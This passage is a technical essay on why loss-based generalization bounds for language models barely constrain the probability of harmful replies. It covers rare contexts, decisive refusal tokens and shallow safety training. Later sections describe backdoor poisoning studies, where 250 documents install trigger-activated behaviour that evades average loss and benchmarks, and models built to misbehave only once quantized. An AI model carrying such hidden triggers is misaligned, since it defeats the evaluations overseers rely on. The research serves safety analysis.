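A larger comparison found bigger changes, though it measured text quality rather than log loss. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of model and rounding method. In nine of them, the quality score stayed within two points of the baseline or improved, while the rate of refusing harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. Four of the nine used GPTQ, the rounding method that Finzi and colleagues applied to Pythia. Pythia models have had no training to refuse requests, so this loss of refusals doesn't apply to them, but it would be a problem for a bound on a chat model.

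The two studies got opposite results for Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar found that GPTQ reduced the model's refusals by 21 points, whereas Kaya found that a GPTQ copy complied 5 points less often than the original. They used different prompts and different copies, and both relied mainly on language models as judges. Neither result establishes whether a compressed model is generally safer or more dangerous than its original.

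Someone can also deliberately make a model behave differently from its rounded copy. Kaya summarizes work by Egashira and colleagues, who built models that behave harmlessly at full precision and misbehave once a user rounds them. Evaluating the original would not reveal the problem. Conversely, if a proof covers the copy and people use the original, the theorem does not rule out a behavior in the original that the copy lacks.

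### Contexts from the training text and new contexts

The token-level bounds cover newly sampled next tokens, but only for the contexts in the text used to compute the bound. A context here is all the text before a given position in the same document.

Suppose one document is a recipe that begins "Add a spoonful of sugar". The average then includes the model's expected loss after "Add a spoonful of", where the new token might be "salt". It does not include the loss after "How much lye is safe to eat?" unless some document opens with exactly those words. Lotfi and colleagues write that the bound ensures generalization when next tokens are redrawn in the contexts from training, "but not on data with contexts that are different".

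"Contexts seen in training" is slightly loose for the LLaMA models. Lotfi and colleagues didn't know what data Meta had used to train them, and the theorem doesn't require the model to have been trained on the text used to compute the bound. The bound covers the contexts in the Amber dataset, whether or not LLaMA2 was trained on them.

Lotfi and colleagues argue that a model usually can't get a low bound by memorizing its training text, even though the contexts are the same, because the next token is too uncertain. Suppose thirteen tokens are equally likely after some context and the training text contains one of them. A model that memorizes this token and gives it almost all of its probability will be right about the new draw only once in thirteen times. With α = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 50,000, its expected loss on the new token is about 17.5 bits, worse than the 15.6 bits of uniform guessing.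 Most long contexts occur only once, so a model that predicts well after them must have learned from other, similar contexts what tends to come next.

To check how uncertain the next token is, the researchers used LLaMA2-7B as a stand-in for the true source of text. For contexts from Amber, many next-token distributions had high entropy. Entropy was highest near the start of a passage, but its average was as high after 768 tokens as after 128.

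Their reply shows that a good token-level bound requires some generalization. The argument works less well where the context practically determines the next token, as in the middle of a famous quotation, because a new token is nearly always the same as the one in the collection and memorizing it is enough. The reply also leaves open how the model behaves on contexts very unlike those in the collection.

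Lotfi and colleagues offer a second piece of evidence that the bounded quantity is meaningful. They estimated it for four GPT-2 models, again drawing the new tokens from LLaMA2-7B, and compared it with the models' published results on other language tasks. It had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy and a 99.1% correlation with perplexity, a standard transformation of log loss. But with only four models that differed mainly in size, almost anything that improves steadily with size would correlate strongly, so the result is weak evidence about any particular behavior.

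The document-level bound covers new contexts because it limits the expected loss on a fresh document from the same source, including every context in that document. It weights all documents equally, whatever their length, so a token in a 100-token post counts a thousand times as much as a token in a 100,000-token book. The token-level bound weights all tokens equally.

This wider coverage requires compression as severe as SubLoRA's. Lotfi and colleagues also discuss treating fixed-length chunks of text as the data points, which would increase their number. The chunks then have to be random draws from one finite dataset, and the bound describes the average over that dataset instead of over new text. In the later paper, Lotfi and colleagues suggest a combined bound that would use both the independence between documents and the dependence between tokens within them, but they leave it to future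 work.

### Human text, prompts and the model's own output

All of these contexts come from collections of existing text. When a model answers a user, the context starts with the user's prompt and, from the second token of the reply onwards, also contains the reply so far.

Even if a prompt matches the beginning of a document in the collection, the reply soon diverges from that document. At the 2.56 nats per token that Zhong and colleagues measured on Reddit stories, the chance that a model writes the same next 20 tokens as a human author is about 10⁻²². After a few words, nearly every context is outside the token-level average, except where the model recites text from the collection. The certified model diverges even faster, because random tokens keep appearing in its output and become part of its context.

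A model can predict human text well one token at a time and still do poorly when continuing its own. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds "constrain only the token-wise generalization gap". They find it intuitive that good next-token prediction should carry over to whole sequences, but say this step still needs to be better understood. They add that bounding log loss on natural text "may be less pertinent" than bounding the difference in quality between the text a model generates and natural text.

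Fixed contexts suit some uses better than others. Lotfi and colleagues give the example of antibody design, where biologists ask a model to modify a known sequence. The starting sequences can come from the training data, so the average in the theorem is close to the quantity the biologists care about. Most chat model users write their own prompts, so the average is much less relevant to the replies they get.

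The difference is also visible in the bounds for chat models. Meta released LLaMA2 in a base version and a version that it had trained further for dialogue. At 2 bits per parameter, Lotfi and colleagues obtained these bounds on Amber:

| Model | Base version (bits per token) | Chat version (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 | 4.54 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.52 | 4.77 |
| LLaMA2-70B | 6.14 | 6.40 |

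At each size, the two versions have the same number of parameters and bits per parameter, so the description-length penalty should be nearly the same. Most of the gap of about a quarter of a bit must therefore come from higher loss on Amber. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that training for dialogue hurts generalization in next-token prediction.

The chat models' higher loss on web pages, code and reference text doesn't mean that they are worse at answering people. Dialogue training deliberately changes how a model continues a text. If a web page goes on to answer a dangerous question and the chat model would decline, its tendency to refuse raises its log loss on that page. A looser bound can therefore partly result from training that makes the model safer, and a tighter bound can mean that the model is more willing to answer as the page does.

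Lotfi and colleagues give a similar warning in the impact statement of their document-level paper. They hope their work will make language models more trustworthy, but note that many aspects of the models, such as biases, "may not be captured by generalization bounds".

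## How far a loss bound limits the probability of a harmful completion

Suppose someone proves a loss bound that covers the model people use and holds for fresh replies to one particular prompt, so it has neither of the limitations in the previous section. An inequality then gives an upper limit on Q(A), the probability that a reply to that prompt is harmful, in terms of the model's excess loss.

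### Grouping the replies

P and Q are now the source's and the model's distributions over whole replies to the prompt, y is one such reply, and ε is the excess loss of the whole reply in nats. An excess loss of 0.05 nats per token gives ε = 25 for a 500-token reply.

For a reply in A, P(y) is P(A) times the probability of y among harmful replies, written P(y|A). Q(y) splits in the same way, so

ln P(y)/Q(y) = ln P(A)/Q(A) + ln P(y|A)/Q(y|A).

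The same holds for replies outside A. Averaging over replies from the source gives an exact identity:

ε = d(P(A)‖Q(A)) + P(A)·K₁ + (1 − P(A))·K₀,

where d(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

K₁ is the divergence between P and Q among the harmful replies, and K₀ is the divergence among the harmless ones. The term d is the divergence that remains if we only record whether each reply is harmful and ignore its wording. None of these divergences can be negative, so dropping K₁ and K₀ leaves

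d(P(A)‖Q(A)) ≤ ε.

If the source never writes a harmful reply to this prompt, P(A) is 0 and d becomes −ln(1 − Q(A)). Rearranging gives

Q(A) ≤ 1 − e^(−ε).

When ε is small, the right-hand side is almost exactly ε.

We can check the identity on the four-token example from the first section, where A contains only "lye" and both versions of the model have an excess loss of 0.125 bits. The original version gives lye the correct probability of 1/8, so d is zero and all of the excess comes from the harmless tokens. The version with lye and flour swapped gives lye 1/4, so d is 0.070 bits and the harmless tokens account for the other 0.055. Any model with the same total excess can give lye a probability of at most about 0.30, where d alone reaches 0.125 bits.

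The next table solves the inequality for whole replies:

| Excess loss per reply, ε (nats) | Largest Q(A) if P(A) = 0 | Largest Q(A) if P(A) = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 12.8% |
| 1 | 63% | 65% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.4% |

Once the excess loss passes a few nats per reply, the limit has no practical value. When the excess is small, the limit allows a larger increase in the probability of something people already write than of something they never write. For example, an excess of 0.001 nats allows the probability of harm to rise from 0 to about 0.1%, or from 1% to about 1.5%. The inequality also limits how far Q(A) can fall below P(A), which a later section uses.

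The inequality also settles one worry from the previous section, that a model's replies soon diverge from human text although the loss only scores human text. If the source never writes anything in A, the model can produce a harmful reply only by choosing, at some point, a token that the source would never choose there. The source could have written the context up to that point, so an expected loss over fresh replies from the source covers it. The probability that the model ever chooses such a token is at most 1 − e^(−ε). But ε is the total over the whole reply, so the limit gets weaker as replies get longer.

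### A model that reaches the limit

Someone might hope for a better inequality with the same ingredients, but there isn't one. Let R be any distribution over harmful replies, and build a model that usually behaves like the source and behaves like R with probability η:

Q = (1 − η)P + ηR.

If P(A) = 0, R gives no probability to any reply that the source can produce. Q therefore gives each of the source's replies exactly 1 − η times its original probability, which raises its loss by −ln(1 − η). So ε = −ln(1 − η), and Q(A) = η = 1 − e^(−ε).

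If η is 1%, the excess loss is 0.01 nats per reply, or 2 × 10⁻⁵ nats per token for a 500-token reply. Zhong and colleagues measured a loss of 2.56 nats per token on Reddit stories, which is more than 100,000 times larger.

This model can write text one token at a time, because any distribution over replies can be split into next-token probabilities. Suppose every harmful reply in R opens with a word that never opens a human reply. The model gives that word a probability of 1%, so its loss on the first token of a human reply is 0.01 nats too high. On every later token of a human reply, its predictions match the source's. If the harmful replies begin like human ones, the extra loss comes where they start to differ, and the total is the same.

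The mixture argument is older than today's language models. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) applied it to image models in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* and credited it to van den Oord and Dambre. They mixed 1% of a good model with 99% of a terrible one, such as random noise. The mixture's loss on any image is at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats, higher than the good model's. For the 32-by-32-pixel photographs they had in mind, the losses of different models could differ by thousands of nats, so an increase of 4.61 would be small by comparison.

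The same numbers are just as unhelpful for text. A model that gives a harmful reply 99 times out of 100 could have an excess loss of 4.61 nats per reply, or 0.009 nats per token over 500 tokens. Finzi and colleagues allow ten times as much for the extra loss from rounding the parameters when they illustrate their bound.

Theis and colleagues also give an example of the opposite failure, a lookup table of stored training images, each with a little noise, that produces convincing pictures but has a very poor loss on new ones. They conclude that log-likelihood and how good a model's samples look are largely independent when the data has many dimensions. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) repeats the 99% noise example and adds that it is hard to tell from such a score how a model is failing, for instance whether it leaves out whole kinds of data.

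However, the 99% example can be misleading about chat models. Suppose the mixture is over whole documents, with the user's prompt as the first part. The prompt is then evidence about which component the document comes from. If R predicts a 50-token prompt worse than P by one nat per token, the odds in favor of R fall from 99 to about 2 × 10⁻²⁰. A model that writes harmful documents 99% of the time without a prompt could therefore be almost perfectly safe after an ordinary prompt. Theis and colleagues made this point to show that a mixture with terrible samples may still do well at tasks like filling in missing pixels.

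The prompt gives no such evidence if R's documents contain the same prompts as P's, followed by harmful replies. Both components then predict the prompt equally well, so the odds stay at 99 to 1. Since ε refers to replies after a fixed prompt, the inequality must cover this case.

### Why extra text costs so little

The inequality is weak because log loss scores a model only on text the source produces. Assigning probability to other text raises the loss only indirectly, because probabilities must add up to 1 and less is left for the source's text. Assigning 1% to harmful replies takes 1% away from the others, which raises the loss by about 0.01 nats per reply, however bad the harmful replies are.

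The function d shows how unequal the two kinds of error are:

| Source, P(A) | Model, Q(A) | Least possible excess loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10⁻⁶ | 0.082 |
| 1% | 10⁻¹² | 0.220 |
| 1% | 0 | infinite |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1% | 0.010 |
| 10⁻¹² | 1% | 0.010 |
| 0 | 1% | 0.010 |

The excess log loss grows without limit when the model underestimates the probability of something people write (top half of the table), but stays at 0.010 nats when the model overestimates the probability of something rare, however rare it is (bottom half). The reverse divergence, KL(Q‖P), would be infinite in the last row, but computing it requires the source's probabilities for the model's own replies, which nobody has. Other divergences come up again in the section on added assumptions.

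This asymmetry affects what training produces whenever a model can't match the source exactly. Theis and colleagues show this by fitting a single bell-shaped distribution to data that comes in separate clusters. Minimizing KL(P‖Q) gives a wide bell that covers all of the data and a lot of empty space. Minimizing either of two other measures of distance gives a narrow bell that covers one cluster and leaves the rest uncovered.

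The recipe example works the same way. Suppose a model can't tell whether it is completing a cake recipe or a soap recipe, and lye only ever occurs in soap. Giving lye a probability of 1/8 in both raises the loss by 0.13 nats at each point in a cake recipe where the model has this uncertainty. Giving it zero in both makes the loss infinite the first time lye appears in a soap recipe. Training on log loss therefore favors the model that sometimes puts lye in cakes. A model that could tell the two recipes apart could avoid both errors, which is one reason to expect larger models to make fewer of them.

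### Working back from one harmful reply a year

Suppose a service writes a billion replies a day, and its developer wants at most one reply a year of some very harmful kind. The service writes 3.65 × 10¹¹ replies a year, so Q(A) has to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹² on average. For the loss to guarantee this, the excess loss also has to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹² nats per reply, because a small excess loss and the largest Q(A) it allows are almost equal. For 500-token replies, that is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ nats per token.

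Existing bounds are nowhere near this. The illustrative bound of Finzi and colleagues is about 1.8 nats per token above a training loss of 2 nats. Unless the model has memorized its training text, its training loss is no lower than the entropy, so the certified excess is at least 1.8 nats per token. The table compares this with the targets:

| | Excess per token (nats) | Excess per 500-token reply (nats) | Largest Q(A) if P(A) = 0 |
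|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful reply a year | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10⁻¹² |
| One harmful reply in a hundred | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.01 | 1% |
| Estimated penalty for LLaMA2-7B on Amber | 0.24 | 120 | 1 − 10⁻⁵² |
| Illustration by Finzi and colleagues | 1.8 | 900 | 1 − 10⁻³⁹¹ |

The row for LLaMA2-7B uses the estimate from the section on compression, which assumed the tighter inequality and a very large training set. Even so, the limit on Q(A) is indistinguishable from 1. A developer who accepted a thousand harmful replies a year, or whose replies were ten times shorter, would still need a bound many orders of magnitude tighter.

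The bounds meaningfully limit the probability of a harmful reply only if the reply is extremely short. With an excess loss of 1.8 nats per token, a one-token reply can be harmful at most 83% of the time. With an excess of 0.24 nats per token, the limit is 21% for one token but 91% for ten. These limits also assume that the average excess applies to the particular prompt, which may not be true (see the next section).

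Measuring the loss on fresh text is more precise than bounding it by compressing the model. If the loss varies by about 2 nats from token to token, and we treat the tokens as independent, it takes about 10¹⁰ tokens to estimate the average to within 2 × 10⁻⁵ nats, which a large laboratory could do. The yearly target would take about 10²⁹ tokens. The total loss can therefore be measured precisely enough for a 1% limit, but the inequality needs the excess loss, which requires knowing the entropy just as precisely.

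### Subtracting an unknown entropy

To bound the excess loss, we subtract a lower bound on the entropy from the loss bound, as the first section explained. With the bound of 3.8 nats per token from the illustration above, the excess is at most 1.8 nats if the entropy is at least 2, and at most 2.4 if the entropy is at least 1.4. If we know only that the entropy isn't negative, the limit is the full 3.8 nats.

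Such a number is hard to get for a real source of text. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length, so reliably counting how often each token follows each context would take far too much text. Instead, they trained models on increasing amounts of data and measured the loss at each context length n, which is an upper limit on the entropy of the next token given the n preceding tokens. With more data, these limits settled towards a common curve, mainly at short context lengths.

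Their theory assumes that the entropy's distance from its final value shrinks in proportion to n^(−γ). They estimate γ at 0.325 for a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and at 0.265 for Wikipedia articles. At those rates, halving the remaining distance takes about 8 times as much context for the stories and 14 times as much for Wikipedia. This fits a remark in *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) that entropy estimates converge extremely slowly. It is therefore unclear whether trends in the estimates are properties of language or results of limited text.

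Extrapolation can give very different answers from the same data. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fits two standard formulas for how loss depends on model size and training data to the results of 117 models trained on program code. With unlimited size and data, one formula predicts a remaining loss of 0.2193 and the other predicts 0.0000008. If these are nats per token, as is usual, the choice of formula changes the estimated entropy of a 500-token program by about 110 nats. Extrapolations for prose are open to the same problem.

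The paper favors a limit near zero, arguing that almost every context of several thousand tokens occurs only once in a corpus, so the next token is determined. This is true of the corpus, but the source of the text might have continued the same context differently. The argument therefore shows that the training loss can approach zero, but it provides little evidence about the source's entropy, which we have to subtract.

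We can compute the entropy of a model's predictions without knowing P and compare it with the model's actual loss. The two would be equal if the model matched the source exactly, but Scheibner and colleagues point out that they could also agree for other reasons, so agreement doesn't prove that the excess loss is small. On web text, they found close agreement at long context lengths for three of their four models. For the fourth, Qwen3 8B, the entropy was systematically lower than the loss.

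Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give another reason. A model is calibrated if tokens it gives a probability of 70% appear 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. They prove that a calibrated model's loss equals the average entropy of its predictions, even when its excess loss is large. A predictor that ignores the context and always gives each token a probability equal to its overall frequency is perfectly calibrated. In the recipe example, such a predictor gives lye the same probability in cakes as in soap, and comparing its loss with the average entropy of its predictions would not reveal the problem.

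Real models also seem to be well calibrated. For each of 45 public models, the researchers fitted a simple correction to the probability of the model's top guess. This reduced the loss on held-out text by less than 0.34% for every model. A better correction might reduce the loss more, so the remaining calibration error may not be small. But if language models are nearly calibrated, we can learn little about the excess from agreement between loss and entropy.

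The relevant entropy also depends on the kind of text. GLM-4.5-Base, one of the models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested, had a loss of 0.353 nats per byte on web pages from August 2026 and 0.417 on a collection from 2019. They caution that the difference may come from the texts themselves, and that a lower loss on another collection isn't a better estimate of entropy. Scheibner and colleagues found that poems were much harder to predict than web pages or Wikipedia articles, but couldn't tell whether this was due to the poems themselves or to what the models had seen in training. For a prompt asking for something dangerous, the relevant entropy is that of replies to that prompt, which can't be obtained from an estimate for web text in general.

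### What a perfect generalization bound would leave

Better proofs and larger training sets will make the bounds tighter. In the theorem of Finzi and colleagues, the smoothing term alone is √(2C), where C is the description length per training token, so certifying an excess of 2 × 10⁻⁵ nats per token requires C to be at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. For a 2-bit copy of LLaMA2-7B, that would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ training tokens, forty million times the size of Amber. The researchers suspect that the smoothing term is pessimistic and that a better proof could remove it, so the number of tokens needed may be lower.

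Even if a future proof removed the whole penalty and showed that the population loss equals the training loss, the training loss could still be higher than the entropy. That difference would be the model's actual excess loss, and no theorem about generalization could reduce it.

We can show that it is large for most models, even without knowing the entropy. If two models have different losses on the same text, the worse model's excess loss is at least the difference. The losses that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured on recent web pages make this comparison possible. The table takes a 500-token reply to be 2,250 bytes and uses their central estimate of the entropy, 0.317 nats per byte, for the last column:

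| Model | Loss (nats per byte) | Least excess per reply (nats) | Estimated excess per reply (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.395 | 138 | 175 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.366 | 72 | 109 |
| GLM-4.5-Base | 0.353 | 43 | 80 |
| Kimi-K2-Base | 0.340 | 15 | 52 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.334 | 0 | 37 |

A model's excess loss is at least its loss minus that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, apart from sampling error over 96 texts. For Kimi-K2-Base, the second-best model in the table, this difference is 15 nats per reply. If its excess were exactly 15 nats, and that were typical of replies to a particular prompt, the inequality would allow the model to give harmful replies more than 99.9999% of the time.

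For the best model, the comparison gives no lower limit on the excess, and the estimate of 37 nats depends on the uncertain entropy. The excess could be anywhere from zero to about 165 nats per reply over the range of entropies that the researchers consider plausible. To reach a 1% limit on Q(A), the entropy would have to be within 0.000005 nats per byte of the model's loss. The data can't rule that out, but nothing suggests it is true.

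Disagreement between models can also reveal excess loss. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities from several models of similar size, then rescaling the results to add up to 1, gives a combined model whose loss is never higher than the average loss of its members. The reduction is part of the members' average excess. But Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that this method would reveal only 17 to 33% of the excess in public model families with a trillion parameters, because the rest consists of errors that the models share. Those projections use the central entropy estimate and extend trends well beyond the measured sizes. Because the method finds only part of the excess, it gives a lower limit, while the inequality requires an upper limit.

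Excess loss falls slowly as models get larger. When the researchers fitted loss against size for families of public models, the excess was proportional to N^(−η) for N parameters, with η between 0.19 and 0.31. Halving the excess therefore takes between 9 and 38 times as many parameters, and reducing it from the estimated 37 nats to 0.01 would take between about 10¹¹ and 10¹⁹ times as many. This extrapolation is crude, because the best model belongs to none of the fitted families and developers also improve models by changing the data and the training method. Those improvements would still have to cut the excess by a factor of several thousand to guarantee that 99 replies in 100 are harmless.

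This does not mean that these models usually write harmful replies. Of the three terms that make up the excess loss in the identity above, only d depends on how often replies are harmful. Nearly all of a model's excess probably comes from K₀, the divergence among harmless replies, for example when the model gives slightly wrong probabilities to ordinary words. If so, Q(A) can be very close to P(A) even though ε is 37 nats. But the average loss only measures the total, and if d made up just 0.01 nats of the 37, the model could write a harmful reply one time in a hundred.

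## Why rare contexts and single tokens barely move the average

The inequality between excess loss and Q(A) applies to a single prompt, and so far we have assumed that the model's excess loss on that prompt is no higher than its average. But a generalization bound limits only the average over all contexts in some body of text. A model with a low average can still have a very high excess loss in a small group of contexts, and those may be the contexts where harm is possible.

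### Dividing by prevalence

Let s be the prevalence of a kind of context, meaning its share of all the contexts that the average covers. Questions about whether lye is safe to eat might have a prevalence of one in a million. If ε is now the average excess loss per token over all contexts, then

ε = s × (average excess in these contexts) + (1 − s) × (average excess in all the others).

The excess loss in any one context is a KL divergence, so neither term can be negative. Dropping the second term gives

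average excess in these contexts ≤ ε/s.

A model that matches the source exactly in every other context reaches this limit, so we can't improve the formula without knowing more about the model. The factor 1/s appears again in a later section, in a theorem about what low loss predicts.

The table uses ε = 0.01 nats per token, about a seventh of the previous section's central estimate for the best public model. It assumes that the source never writes anything harmful in these contexts and that a single token determines whether the model does.

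| Prevalence, s | Largest excess in these contexts (nats) | Largest Q(A) | Average excess needed to limit Q(A) to 1% (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contexts | 0.01 | 1% | 10⁻² |
| 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 10⁻³ |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 63% | 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 99.995% | 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 in a million | 10,000 | 100% | 10⁻⁸ |

A prevalence of one in a million still amounts to a lot of text. Amber has 1.2 trillion tokens, so 1.2 million of them would be of this kind.

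A limit of 10,000 nats is far higher than any loss a smoothed model can have on one token. That loss is at most ln(V/α), which is 13.1 nats for a vocabulary of V = 50,000 tokens and α = 0.1. The average therefore gives no information about how the model behaves in these contexts.

One completely wrong prediction in every billion tokens adds 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ nats to the average. The certified gap in Finzi and colleagues' illustration is 1.8 nats, more than a hundred million times as large. A gap that size would allow a model to be completely wrong on one token in seven if it matched the source on the other six.

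The data used to compute the bound may not include any of the rare contexts. Finzi and colleagues estimated the training loss from 10,000 randomly chosen tokens with their contexts. A kind of context that occurs once per million tokens has about a 1% chance of appearing in such a sample. The estimate is still valid for the average, because smoothing limits how much the missing contexts could have added to it.

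### When use differs from the training text

People don't use a model on a random sample of its training text. We can transfer a loss guarantee from one mix of contexts to another, but at a price. For each context c, let r(c) be its probability in use divided by its probability in the training text. Then

average excess in use = average of r(c) × (excess in c) over the training text ≤ r_max × ε,

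where r_max is the largest value of the ratio. The inequality becomes an equality when all of the model's excess loss is in the contexts with the largest ratio.

Suppose recipes make up 2% of the training text, and a cooking app uses the model only for recipes. If the app's recipes resemble those in the training text, r_max is 50. An average excess of 0.01 nats per token in training then guarantees only that the average excess in the app is at most 0.5 nats per token. A model within that limit could still make a harmful choice at a single token up to 39% of the time. Dividing the average excess by a context's prevalence is the special case in which people use the model only for that kind of context.

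The ratio gets much larger when the contexts are whole prompts. Suppose users' prompts are 50 tokens long and the web source gives each token, on average, a log probability one nat lower than the users' own distribution does. The logarithm of the ratio then averages 50 nats over the users' prompts, so the largest ratio is at least e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. The average excess on web text would have to be below 2 × 10⁻²⁴ nats to guarantee an excess of at most 0.01 nats in use.

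If the training text could never contain a prompt that people use, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee doesn't transfer. This is usually the case with token-level bounds, because Lotfi and colleagues average over the contexts in one fixed collection, and nearly every new prompt is missing from it.

A developer could instead measure the loss on logged conversations, which resemble future use much more closely. But people who want a harmful reply can keep changing their prompts until they find a context in which the model does badly, and a log of ordinary conversations may contain no such contexts.

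### The tokens that decide a reply

Averaging over the tokens of a reply hides differences in the same way. Suppose the source always refuses a certain request, and one token near the start of a 500-token reply determines whether the reply is a refusal. A model that refuses half the time has an excess loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, on that token. If it matches the source on the other 499 tokens, its average excess loss is 0.0014 nats per token.

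Another model might always refuse but be 0.002 nats worse on each of the other tokens. Its loss would be higher than that of the model that complies half the time, although its replies would be much safer. If such requests account for only one token in a million, complying half the time adds just 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ nats to the overall average.

Chat models seem to depend heavily on a few tokens. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base versions, which were not trained to refuse requests. They calculated the KL divergence between the two versions' next-token predictions at each position in harmful replies to 330 requests. It was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones, so the safety training had mainly changed how replies begin.

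The researchers also tested whether the opening alone is enough to make a reply safe. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 69% of the requests. When they started its reply with a few words of refusal, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the words. The base model had already learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain this concentration in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Training changes the parameters in proportion to the gradient of the loss, which is small wherever the model already predicts the next token confidently. They prove that if the base model gives each later token of a refusal a probability above 1 − u, the gradient of its predictions there is at most a constant times √(2u). When u is small, safety training therefore has little effect beyond the refusal's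 opening.

Their measurements only partly support the assumption. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave the next token much higher probabilities after the first few positions, but the researchers call this a "soft" version of what the theorem assumes and argue that a probability of about 0.5 is already high for open-ended text. With u = 0.5, the theorem's limit is no lower than one that holds for any prediction. The explanation is plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish it for these models. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) proposes instead that early tokens receive a stronger training signal because they affect every later prediction.

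Newer training methods can extend the change further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses the tokens of unsafe replies at each position. With a standard method, the average suppression between positions 20 and 100 was 3.3. Training in stages raised it to 9.0, averaged over three models. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety, and their divergence from the base model stayed high throughout replies to safety-related prompts.

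Tokens can still be decisive when they are no longer at the start of a response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models' safety training as shallow, and its method has the model write an assessment before deciding whether to answer. The divergence was highest around the token that records the decision, then gradually disappeared.

*SAVeR²* found that the divergence from the base model stayed very low on a general dataset. The developers wanted this result because it means the safety training did little damage to the model's other abilities. But it also means a bound on average loss over general text would be nearly the same before and after the training that made the model safer.

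Adding up the divergence over a whole reply doesn't solve the problem either, because much of it is unrelated to safety. *EOPSA* (2026), which trains a student model to match a safer teacher, sorted the tokens on which the two models' predictions differed. Safety-related tokens made up 29.0% of these tokens and accounted for 48.3% of the divergence. The remaining 51.7% came from tokens such as function words, which are mostly a matter of style.

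A model can have information about the harm even when the divergence late in a reply is low. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal activations distinguish harmful from harmless replies more clearly as the reply gets longer. The signal was strong at special marker tokens that the researchers inserted and much weaker at the reply's own tokens. Log loss scores only the next-token probabilities, so it can miss this information.

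### Behavior learned from 250 documents

A very small share of the training text can teach a model a behavior that appears only in rare contexts. In the largest experiment on this, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) added poisoned documents to models' training text to install a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the context contains a particular trigger phrase. Here the behavior was writing gibberish.

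They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about twenty tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and twice that amount. The training text contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and they repeated each setup three times.

The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of text the models wrote with and without the trigger. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss in nats per token, and they considered an increase of 50 enough to show that the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

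| Model | Training tokens | Poisoned share with 250 documents | Backdoor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | Yes |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% | Yes |

The attack worked just as well on the largest model, even though the poisoned share of its training text was about 22 times smaller. Its success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share. A behavior that takes a fixed number of documents to learn will therefore have less effect on the average loss as training sets grow.

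The 250 poisoned documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 1.6 of every million training tokens for the largest model. With smoothing, the losses of two models on one token can differ by at most about 13 nats. So if one model learned the backdoor and another learned nothing from the poisoned documents but is otherwise the same, their average losses on this training text can differ by at most about 2 × 10⁻⁵ nats. That is about 85,000 times smaller than the certified gap of 1.8 nats.

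Learning the backdoor probably lowers the loss on the training text, because the poisoned documents continue with gibberish after the trigger. The backdoor correctly predicts that source, so it doesn't add to the model's excess loss. If the bound is about clean text instead, the backdoor is a mistake, but the trigger almost never appears there, so the average loss barely changes.

In a separate experiment, the researchers continued training Pythia-6.9B with a few batches of poisoned text that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. Its accuracy on eight standard benchmarks changed by at most one percentage point, so they also did not reveal the backdoor.

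The main experiment doesn't show that an attacker could make a deployed chat model dangerous with the same number of documents. Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and a harmful one may take more documents to learn. The researchers also didn't show that such a backdoor survives safety training before release. When they imitated this training by teaching the Pythia model to answer German questions in English, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero.

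A more harmful behavior was tested only in fine-tuning, where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Without the trigger, the model continued to refuse.

Poisoning can also shift behavior without any trigger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) added text favoring one of two entities to the training data and measured how often the models preferred that entity. For a model with 65 million parameters, the rate rose from 55.3% to 58.3% when one token in 100,000 was poisoned, and to 73.9% when one in 1,000 was. After further training to follow instructions, that model kept about 40% of the shift, and a model with 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

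In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) prove that when the loss on clean text varies smoothly around the parameter values that minimize it, a small share of poisoned training data moves the parameters in proportion to that share. Small parameter changes from those values barely affect the clean loss, so the extra clean loss is generally proportional to the square of the share.

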